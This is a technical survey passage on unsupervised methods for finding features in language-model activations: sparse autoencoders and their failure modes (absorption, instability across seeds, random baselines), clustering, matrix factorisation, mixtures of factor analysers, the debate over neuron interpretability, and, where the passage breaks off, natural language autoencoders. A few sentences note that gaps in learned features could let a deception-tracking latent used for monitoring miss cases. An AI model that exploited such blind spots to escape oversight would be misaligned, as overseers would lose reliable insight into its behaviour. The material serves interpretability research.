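The encoder's assumptions about flat boundaries and equal dimensions are the least obvious. Hindupur and colleagues identify them by working out where in activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, and JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Suppose a model represents numbers by their position along a straight line. A single latent of either kind can pick out the numbers above 25, but not only those between 15 and 25, because the side of a flat boundary that contains that range also contains all the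 numbers above it or all the numbers below it.

A TopK latent is active only if its value ranks among the $k$ largest, so the region where it is active also depends on the other latents. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling the activation doubles every value and leaves the ranking unchanged. TopK can then separate concepts by the activation's direction but not by its length. It also uses the same number of latents for every activation, which amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU can vary that number. Hindupur and colleagues built another encoder, SpaDE, to handle both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it found concepts that the others missed. But to choose the right encoder, an investigator has to know something about the geometry of the features before finding them.

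### Absorption

Sparsity causes trouble when one feature never occurs without another. The word "short" always starts with S, but many other words do too. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, and let each feature have a strength of 1 when present. The activation for "short" is then $p + c$, and there are two ways to rebuild it exactly:

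- Separate latents along $p$ and $c$, each with a strength of 1, cost 2 in the sparsity term.
- One latent along the normalised sum, $(p+c)/\sqrt 2$, needs a strength of $\sqrt 2$ and costs about 1.41.

Training therefore favours the merged latent. The autoencoder still needs a latent along $p$ for words such as "sun", but that latent must now stay inactive on "short". The encoder weights $p - c$ achieve this, since they give 1 for $p$ and 0 for $p + c$. The resulting latent looks like one for "starts with S" but misses "short".

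Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that even partial merging lowers the loss. In their proof the merged direction is longer than 1, so the cost falls from 2 to 1. With directions of length 1, moving a fraction $\delta$ of the parent feature into the child's latent gives a cost of

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which is 2 with no merging, 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Their simulation shows that a shortage of latents isn't the cause. An autoencoder with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared, although there was still a latent for every feature.

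In a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, one latent detected words starting with S fairly well but was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter and found that setting this second latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along a probe for "starts with S", zeroing it had no significant effect, so the latent was supplying the information about the first letter.

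Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it requires the main latent to be completely inactive and one other latent to dominate. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, extended the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

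This kind of failure matters most for monitoring, where a latent that seems to track deception could have exceptions that don't appear among its strongest examples.

Later designs try to remove the incentive for absorption. In Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and others proposed in 2025, a small group of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger group containing the first must do the same, and so on. A latent for "starts with S" in the smallest group can't rely on a latent outside the group to cover "short", because the smallest group is also scored without that latent. In a simulation by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered a few more moderately frequent features than similar designs but missed some of the most frequent ones. The simulated features were independent, so the simulation couldn't show whether the design reduces absorption.

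### Splitting and combining

Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a smaller autoencoder and three in a larger one. The three responded to letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Such splitting does little harm if each new latent is still easy to recognise.

Independent features can merge as well. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine can have a latent for each combination and use only one. A larger autoencoder can therefore become sparser by learning combinations, even though six features were enough.

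Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. To test for completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. If the reconstruction error fell, the added latent contained information that the smaller autoencoder lacked, and if it rose, the latent duplicated something already there. They found many latents of both kinds, so the smaller autoencoders had missed some information altogether.

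To test whether latents can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of the first. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the directions share components, but the second autoencoder's results also depend on its chosen size and sparsity. A model might also use "Einstein" as a unit even if its direction overlaps with that of "scientist". Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

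### The same data with a different seed

The latents can change even when the data and settings stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired latents one to one across the two autoencoders to maximize their similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

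Only 42% of the latents were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others. Two runs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 shared 30% of them. Longer training raised the overlap, while more latents or a larger $k$ lowered it. Autoencoders with the $\lVert f \rVert_1$ penalty overlapped more than TopK ones.

The threshold of 0.7 is quite lenient. The merged latent from the absorption example has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "starts with S", so the two would count as the same in the decoder comparison. Unshared latents can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, so a single run can evidently miss features that people would find easy to understand.

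Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in almost every run or almost none.

The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for this, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

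Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different runs choose different axes within the same subspace, as in the rotation argument. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run did about as well on another run, which supports this. But the unstable latents effectively spread over about 60% of the space's dimensions, so agreement on the subspace doesn't narrow down the possible axes much.

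They also built a more reproducible dictionary by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly training the result further. Its reconstructions were almost as accurate as those of a standard autoencoder. Pooling makes the dictionary depend less on how any single run started, but it can't correct errors common to every run.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

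Researchers can check autoencoders, like probes, against a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of each model with random weights. As a control, they also gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

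The descriptions were scored by "fuzzing", in which a language model is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. In the larger models, the random copies scored close to the trained model, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the random copies were easier to tell apart from the trained model.

Even a random network keeps different words apart, so an autoencoder can find an easily described latent for a single word without the network having learned anything. As this would suggest, Heap and colleagues found that latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies remained tied to one or a few. They conclude that the average score misses how abstract a latent is, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

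Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They started with a simulation that had 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variation.

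They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with restricted versions. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder weights. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The soft-frozen version did almost as well as full training. It explained 79% of the variation, compared with 85% for full training, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It was equally good at changing one fact about a city without changing others. But its directions were not really random. A direction made of 0.8 times a random vector and 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction satisfies the restriction, and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. The similar results show that the tests tolerate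 badly aligned latents, not that training learns nothing.

The completely fixed versions are the stricter comparison, and full training clearly beat them. The fixed versions explained only 58% to 60% of the variation and did worse at changing facts. But they came close on one test, in which Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it. The version with fixed random directions was 70% accurate, the same as the fully trained one. Its encoder could still learn when to activate each latent, and many concepts will match at least one of the 73,728 latents by luck. Finding a latent that fits a concept is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has isolated the model's own feature.

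### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that variation between runs is compatible with a fixed set of features, though it seems to be evidence against one. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ "atomic" features from a very large fixed set. They prove that if these features occur in enough combinations, any exact description of the activations with fewer directions in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once.

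Real dictionaries are too small to contain all the atomic features, so the theory also has to cover incomplete ones. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most frequent. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ approximately recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer features pass the test, while those that already passed stay. The guarantee is weak. If the $i$-th most frequent feature occurs in proportion to $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number grows only with $\sqrt m$, so a dictionary four times as large is sure of only twice as many features. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more than this.

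They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used about 90 million texts and TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents, and again counted a cosine similarity of 0.7 as a match:

- **Size.** About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries.
- **Training data.** Dictionaries from different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components the median was 1%.
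- **Hierarchies.** With 512 latents, one latent was active on 96% of the test words starting with "ab" and worked for other words starting with "a" too. With 2,048 latents, the best match for "starts with a" caught only 24% of the "ab" words. With 131,072, it caught 95%.

The last result seems to conflict with absorption, which should get worse in larger dictionaries. The type of sparsity partly explains this. Merging reduces a penalty on activation strengths at any dictionary size. TopK doesn't penalize an extra active latent within its limit of $k$, so merging has no advantage once $k$ is large enough. Peng and colleagues found that the dip at middle sizes disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries the same $k$ as the largest.

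The theory also allows a child feature to be stronger than its parent. Suppose the child, "short", has a strength of 2 and the parent, "starts with S", has a strength of 1, so that the activation is $p + 2c$. A latent along $p + c$ that supplies the $2c$ also supplies $2p$, but the activation contains only $p$. The latent for $p$ can't subtract the excess because strengths can't be negative. Chanin and colleagues proved their result for features of equal, fixed strength. Measurements would be needed to tell which assumption is closer to the truth for real models.

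### Do embedding models explain the disagreement?

Peng and colleagues did not test a language model's internal activations, but they name the residual stream as the next step. Embeddings might well be easier to decompose, since each one summarises a text, while a token's activation also has to help predict the next token. However, differences in dictionary size account for some of the disagreement between the studies. The table shows how many latents had a match in a run with a different seed.

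| Study | Activations | Latents | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | 30% |

The share falls steadily as dictionary size increases, for both kinds of activation. At 32,768 latents, the embedding model's share is only 12 percentage points higher than Pythia's, and Paulo and Belrose's rule for a match was stricter because it included the encoder. The rows also differ in training data and sparsity, so they don't isolate the effect of size, but Paulo and Belrose saw the same decline when they varied only size. So embedding models don't seem to be the main reason for the difference in stability. The 70% figure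 comes from a small dictionary. At 32,768 latents, Peng and colleagues found that 48% of the Gemini directions persisted in both larger dictionaries.

Frequency accounts for much of the remaining variation in which latents recur across runs. In the larger dictionaries of Peng and colleagues, latents that were active more often were more likely to persist. The stable latents in GPT-2 and the recovered features in Korznikov and colleagues' simulation were also the more frequent ones. Investigators can therefore expect common features to appear in almost any run. But a feature for a rare behaviour, which may be the one a safety researcher is looking for, could be missing from a particular dictionary even if the model has it.

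The use of embeddings could still explain why general features returned in the largest dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested "starts with a" by embedding single words, whereas Chanin and colleagues read activations from the middle of a prompt, where many other features are active. Chanin and colleagues also compared only two sizes in Gemma, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and both may fall in the range where the theory predicts a dip. Training much larger TopK autoencoders on a residual stream with several values of $k$ and repeating the first-letter test would show whether larger dictionaries recover the missing words.

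## Clusters, factorisations and single neurons

Sparse autoencoders are one way to split activations into parts without concept labels. Researchers have also clustered activations, factorised the activity of whole MLP layers, and gone back to studying neurons one at a time. These methods make different assumptions about what a feature looks like.

| Method | One unit is | Main assumption | Number of units tried |
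|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive k-means | a group of nearby activations | Each activation belongs to one group | 64 to 2,048 |
| Density clustering | a dense region of any shape | Concepts are denser than their surroundings | The algorithm decides |
| Clustered differences | a recurring difference between activations | Noise is equal in all directions | 6,144 |
| Semi-nonnegative factorisation | a pattern across MLP neurons | Patterns add and never subtract | 100 to 400 |
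| Mixture of factor analysers | a region with ten axes of its own | Activations form bell-shaped clouds | 1,000 to 32,000 |
| Single neurons | one hidden unit of an MLP | The model computes with its neurons | The model's design decides |

### Grouping similar activations

K-means clustering puts each activation $a_i$ into one of a fixed number of groups. It starts from guessed centres, then alternates between assigning every activation to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its group. Both steps lower

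$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - c_{g(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $c_{g(i)}$ is the centre, or centroid, of the group containing $a_i$. If a group holds a share $s$ of all activations, its centroid differs from the overall mean $\mu$ by

$$c - \mu = (1-s)\,(c - \mu_{\text{rest}}).$$

If an investigator labelled the group's members as positive and everything else as negative, the difference in means would be exactly this direction. The last step of k-means therefore uses the simplest labelled estimator, but an algorithm chooses the groups rather than an investigator.

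In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in two- and three-word sentences, then clustered its activations. Nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although the network had never received these categories. In 2026 an independent researcher applied k-means to 1 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. The procedure first formed 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two in each of five rounds, giving 2,048.

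Many clusters had a recognisable theme. A cluster of nouns divided into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The word "in" had separate clusters for its use after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence. Other splits made less sense. For example, "is", "was" and "are" appeared on both sides of a division among verbs.

To measure coherence, the researcher took 20 snippets from one cluster and one snippet from each of 20 others, and asked a language model which set came from a single cluster. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents.

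The researcher warns that the clusters' examples were chosen from far more activations than the latents' examples. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 activations to choose from, so the 20 closest to the centroid were the top 0.01%. The researcher estimates that each latent had only about 39, so its 20 examples included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. This estimate divides the number of activations by the number of latents. Because a token usually activates many latents at once, each latent may have had more than 39, but probably still far fewer than each cluster.

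Clusters can also pass the test by tracking single words. A cluster containing nothing but "in" would pass easily, and even a network with random weights could produce one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes plausible explanations of random networks produced by several kinds of method, including causal analysis. Clustering also needs to be tested on random networks. The researcher lists this as work still to do, along with checking whether the clusters change with the random seed.

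In a causal test, the researcher replaced the activation at a prompt's last token with a vector pointing along a cluster's centroid. After "import java", Qwen normally continues with Java's own packages. When the vector pointed along the centroid of an "org" cluster, Qwen continued with an "org" package instead. But the replacement overwrites everything the activation contained, and an activation copied from any single "org" token might have had the same effect. The centroid is evidently a meaningful activation, but the model doesn't necessarily use the cluster as a unit.

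Clustering also assigns each activation to one cluster, whereas many features can be active at once. Eleven independent yes-or-no features have 2,048 combinations, the same as the number of clusters in the finished tree. When there are fewer clusters than combinations, k-means mostly keeps the distinctions that account for the largest distances. The number of clusters the researcher chooses therefore affects which features can appear.

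### Rings and other shapes

K-means favours compact groups, so it would cut the circle of weekdays into arcs. Engels and colleagues clustered the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of the activations, grouping latents with similar directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked for groups whose reconstructions did not separate into independent one-dimensional parts. This revealed circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The search used no list of concepts, but a person still had to recognise that a group represented days.

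In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a dense region of any shape. For each layer, they compress the activations of 100,000 tokens from 5,000 sentences to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. The HDBSCAN algorithm then searches for dense regions. It determines the number of clusters itself and leaves out isolated points as noise.

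Across the models and layers, a median of 45% of tokens belonged to a cluster. The share fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones, so the method usually leaves most tokens in later layers without a concept. Specht and colleagues also influenced the number of clusters indirectly by requiring at least 50 members in each, so a concept that marks fewer than one token in 2,000 can't form a cluster. They kept this minimum from earlier work on images to avoid tuning it for each layer.

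A language model then sorted the clusters into types, labelling 53% of those from Qwen3-8B as syntax and 40% as meaning. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the two shares were about equal. Specht and colleagues used the clusters to compare layers and models, but did not test whether changing a cluster's activations changes the model's output.

### Recurring differences

In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) cluster the differences between activations. They subtract one activation from the other in randomly chosen pairs of samples, then run a version of k-means on the results. A difference that recurs in many pairs becomes a centroid, which serves as a concept direction. The method gives less weight to directions along which most samples score near zero and a few score very high, because these would otherwise produce many redundant clusters.

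The difference $x_i - x_j$ between two samples is the best direction for separating two groups centred on them only if the noise around them is equal in every direction. Two random texts also tend to differ in several features, so averaging within a cluster has to remove the unwanted ones.

Cornet and colleagues tested 6,144 concepts per model on labelled datasets of images, text and audio. For each labelled attribute, they found the concept whose score predicted it best. Their method beat the other unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks. However, using labels to choose the best of 6,144 concepts makes success easier, and ranking the methods doesn't show how much any of them found. For the sentiment of film reviews in DeBERTa, a text encoder, their method had a prediction loss of 0.685 and the best sparse autoencoder had 0.684, both close to the 0.693 expected from guessing.

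The number of concepts is the method's only setting, but the concepts it finds also depend on the choice of data. For example, an investigator who supplies only paintings will get differences between paintings. The text models tested were two encoders and the 70-million-parameter Pythia, so the method's performance on large chat models is unknown.

### Factorising the activity of MLP neurons

An MLP computes an activation $a_i$ for each of its neurons, then adds a fixed vector $v_i$ for each neuron to the residual stream, scaled by that activation:

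$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, look for sets of neurons that tend to be active together. (The version in the proceedings of the 2026 ACL conference has the title *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*.) They collect the neuron activations for many tokens in a matrix $A$, with one column per token, and look for two smaller matrices that minimise

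$$\lVert A - ZY \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } Y \geq 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a pattern across the neurons. $Y$ records how strongly each feature is present in each token, so an investigator can see directly which tokens a feature came from. The method keeps only the largest entries in each column of $Z$, so that a feature involves few neurons.

Requiring non-negative strengths rules out many rotated solutions but doesn't make the answer unique. Suppose one token uses only feature $z_1$ and another uses only $z_2$, each with a strength of 1. The features $z_1$ and $z_2 - z_1$ fit equally well, because the other token can use both:

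$$z_1 + (z_2 - z_1) = z_2.$$

The limit on neurons per feature may favour one solution, but Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that different starting values may give different features. They did not compare starting values systematically.

To test the features, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the tokens where it was most active, then write five sentences with the described concept and five without. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to the sentences with the concept, where chance would give about 50%. Public sparse autoencoders scored about the same. Autoencoders with the same number of units and the same training data did worse, but they were hard to train at that size.

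Shafran and colleagues tested steering by adding each feature while Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the concept. The factorisation beat sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat a difference in means computed from 72 sentences with the concept and 72 without. Shafran and colleagues attribute this to unrelated properties of the positive sentences, which confound the difference in means. In later layers, however, the feature descriptions came from the tokens that a feature makes more likely, so the test there is partly circular.

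Their most detailed example concerns the days of the week. The features for the seven days shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core neurons in GPT-2 Large raised the logits (the raw scores behind the model's probabilities) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised the logit of that day, by 0.5 for Tuesday and 4.5 for Thursday, and lowered those of nearly all the other days.

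The causal evidence is good, but the weekday features came from a collection of sentences about units of time. Choosing that collection partly substituted for labelling, because it ensured that weekdays would account for much of the variation. The experiments also used at most 400 features, and Shafran and colleagues don't know whether the method works with thousands.

### Regions with axes of their own

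A direction may not have a single meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that makes a model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. If a direction stood for one feature, applying it more strongly should only strengthen that feature. Results like this are a reason to model an activation's position as well as its direction.

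Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do so with a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It describes an activation in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are the directions in which activations there mainly vary, $z_k$ gives the position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each region is a Gaussian cloud with its own shape. Training adjusts the clouds to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

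Unlike k-means, the mixture model takes the shape of each cloud into account. Suppose one cloud is centred at $(0,0)$ with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis, and another is centred at $(5,0)$ with a standard deviation of 1. The clouds have the same spread along the second axis and are equally common. K-means would assign the point $(3,0)$ to the second cloud, whose centre is closer. The mixture model gives the first cloud a probability of 60%, because the point is one standard deviation from the first centre and two from the second.

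Shafran and colleagues trained models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each on 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B. One region was for the word "National". Its centre promoted words such as "Museum" and "Championship", and its individual axes promoted narrower sets, such as "League" and "Football" or "Commission" and "Congress". Broader concepts tend to span several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

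The individual axes inside a region are not identifiable, because rotating them leaves the Gaussian cloud unchanged. Shafran and colleagues point out that only the subspace the axes span has a fixed meaning. Their examples of single axes with clear themes should therefore carry little weight, because another training run could return mixtures of those axes.

They also tested whether the parts could locate information the model uses, such as a place's continent or the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A successful method finds the part of the activation that carries this information, so changing that part changes the model's answer accordingly. The table gives the accuracy for four kinds of component and for a subspace learned directly from labels.

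| Model and information | Principal components | Autoencoder latents | Regions and axes | Raw coordinates | Subspace learned from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
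| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The regions and axes beat autoencoder latents on all eight tasks and the labelled subspace on two. But a mask trained on labelled examples selected which regions and axes to use, and the mixture model had been trained on the benchmark's training texts. The test therefore shows that regions and axes found without labels are useful when labels guide the selection, but not that the method can locate a piece of information without labels.

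In Gemma, the cluster centres alone were enough for continent, language and country. But accuracy for answer position fell from 80% to 39% without the axes, so plain clustering would have missed much of that information.

In steering tests, moving activations towards a region's centre worked better than adding autoencoder latents in most settings, and roughly doubled the median score in Gemma. A simple written instruction and a steering method trained with labels both beat every unsupervised method. Using more regions made each one narrower but didn't consistently improve steering, so steering results don't indicate how many regions to use.

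### Why researchers moved away from neurons

An investigator who studies single neurons does not have to choose how many units to look for. The rotation problem does not arise either, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and rotating the neurons' axes would change what the layer computes. For a given model, the neurons are also the same whatever corpus or random seed the investigator uses.

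Interpretability researchers moved away from single neurons because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached a similar conclusion for AlexNet, another early image model, which principal components explained better than neurons did.

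### The case for neurons in 2026

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata therefore argues that the original neurons mixed unrelated features because of a fault in the architecture, not because networks must do so.

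The essay also gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

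The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that come to respond to associated inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person can follow how such a neuron developed, but its current inputs may still look unrelated.

Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. The paper reports three main results:

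- **Sparsity.** Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
- **Few roles.** Tigges and colleagues traced which neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, then grouped its activations by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- **Prediction.** Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, values simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

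Random text is an easy comparison, because few random passages are close to any specific topic. The simulation is a stricter test, because it involves predicting from the description how strongly the neuron responds to each token. But it covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that descriptions work best.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing which units contribute to an output. This weakens one reason for training a dictionary, although sparse units aren't necessarily easy to describe.

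In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector, so it may have the same effect in contexts that seem unrelated. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

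They interpret these vectors with the J-lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Computing the J-lens involves nudging the residual stream at one layer and measuring the average effect on the final layer, which can then be translated into tokens (Elie, *J-space, open models*).

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The neurons' output vectors also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. The 1% figure is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because such a neuron usually still has an output with one recognisable meaning.

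### A smaller share but a larger number

Part of Goodfire's case is based on one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the loss to rise by 2.9% in each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

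When the share falls, each token depends on a smaller part of the network. But a complete account of one prediction still involves more units if their number rises, even if each unit has a clear description. In the largest Gemma model, that account would include about 4,600 neurons in each of the 62 layers.

inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire's test left out the shared expert, which processes every token. Goodfire kept about 8% of the neurons in the selected experts. Once the shared expert counts too, that rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though ranking all of them together brings the share needed down to 12%.

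The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to an expert, that expert's neurons will respond to little else, whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked nearly as selective when k-means, rather than the router, divided the tokens into groups. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

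### What counts as one meaning, and on which texts

Much of the disagreement is about what "one meaning" requires. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use: a unit might respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or be impossible to divide further. The "John" neuron does well on causal role but badly on coherent inputs. People may therefore agree on all the measurements of such neurons but disagree about whether to count them as clean.

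The choice of text is a separate problem. The model's design fixes which neurons exist, but people choose the corpus on which researchers describe and test them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that Goodfire's conclusions depend on what that corpus contains, since interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, strange tokens that trigger odd behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

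A neuron's role on such texts could differ from its role on ordinary ones. Cutting weak activations might also do more damage there, because a failure on rare inputs barely changes the average loss over ordinary text. testingthewaters proposes that any explanation of this kind should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

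## Describing activations in words without a fixed list of concepts

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in May 2026, turns an activation directly into text. Clusters, latents and neurons, by contrast, are numbered units that somebody has to describe afterwards. Because an NLA's description can use any words, the investigator doesn't have to choose a list of concepts or a number of units.

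### A round trip through text

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study.

- **The verbaliser** receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, and the activation $h$ takes the place of that token's input vector. The verbaliser then writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
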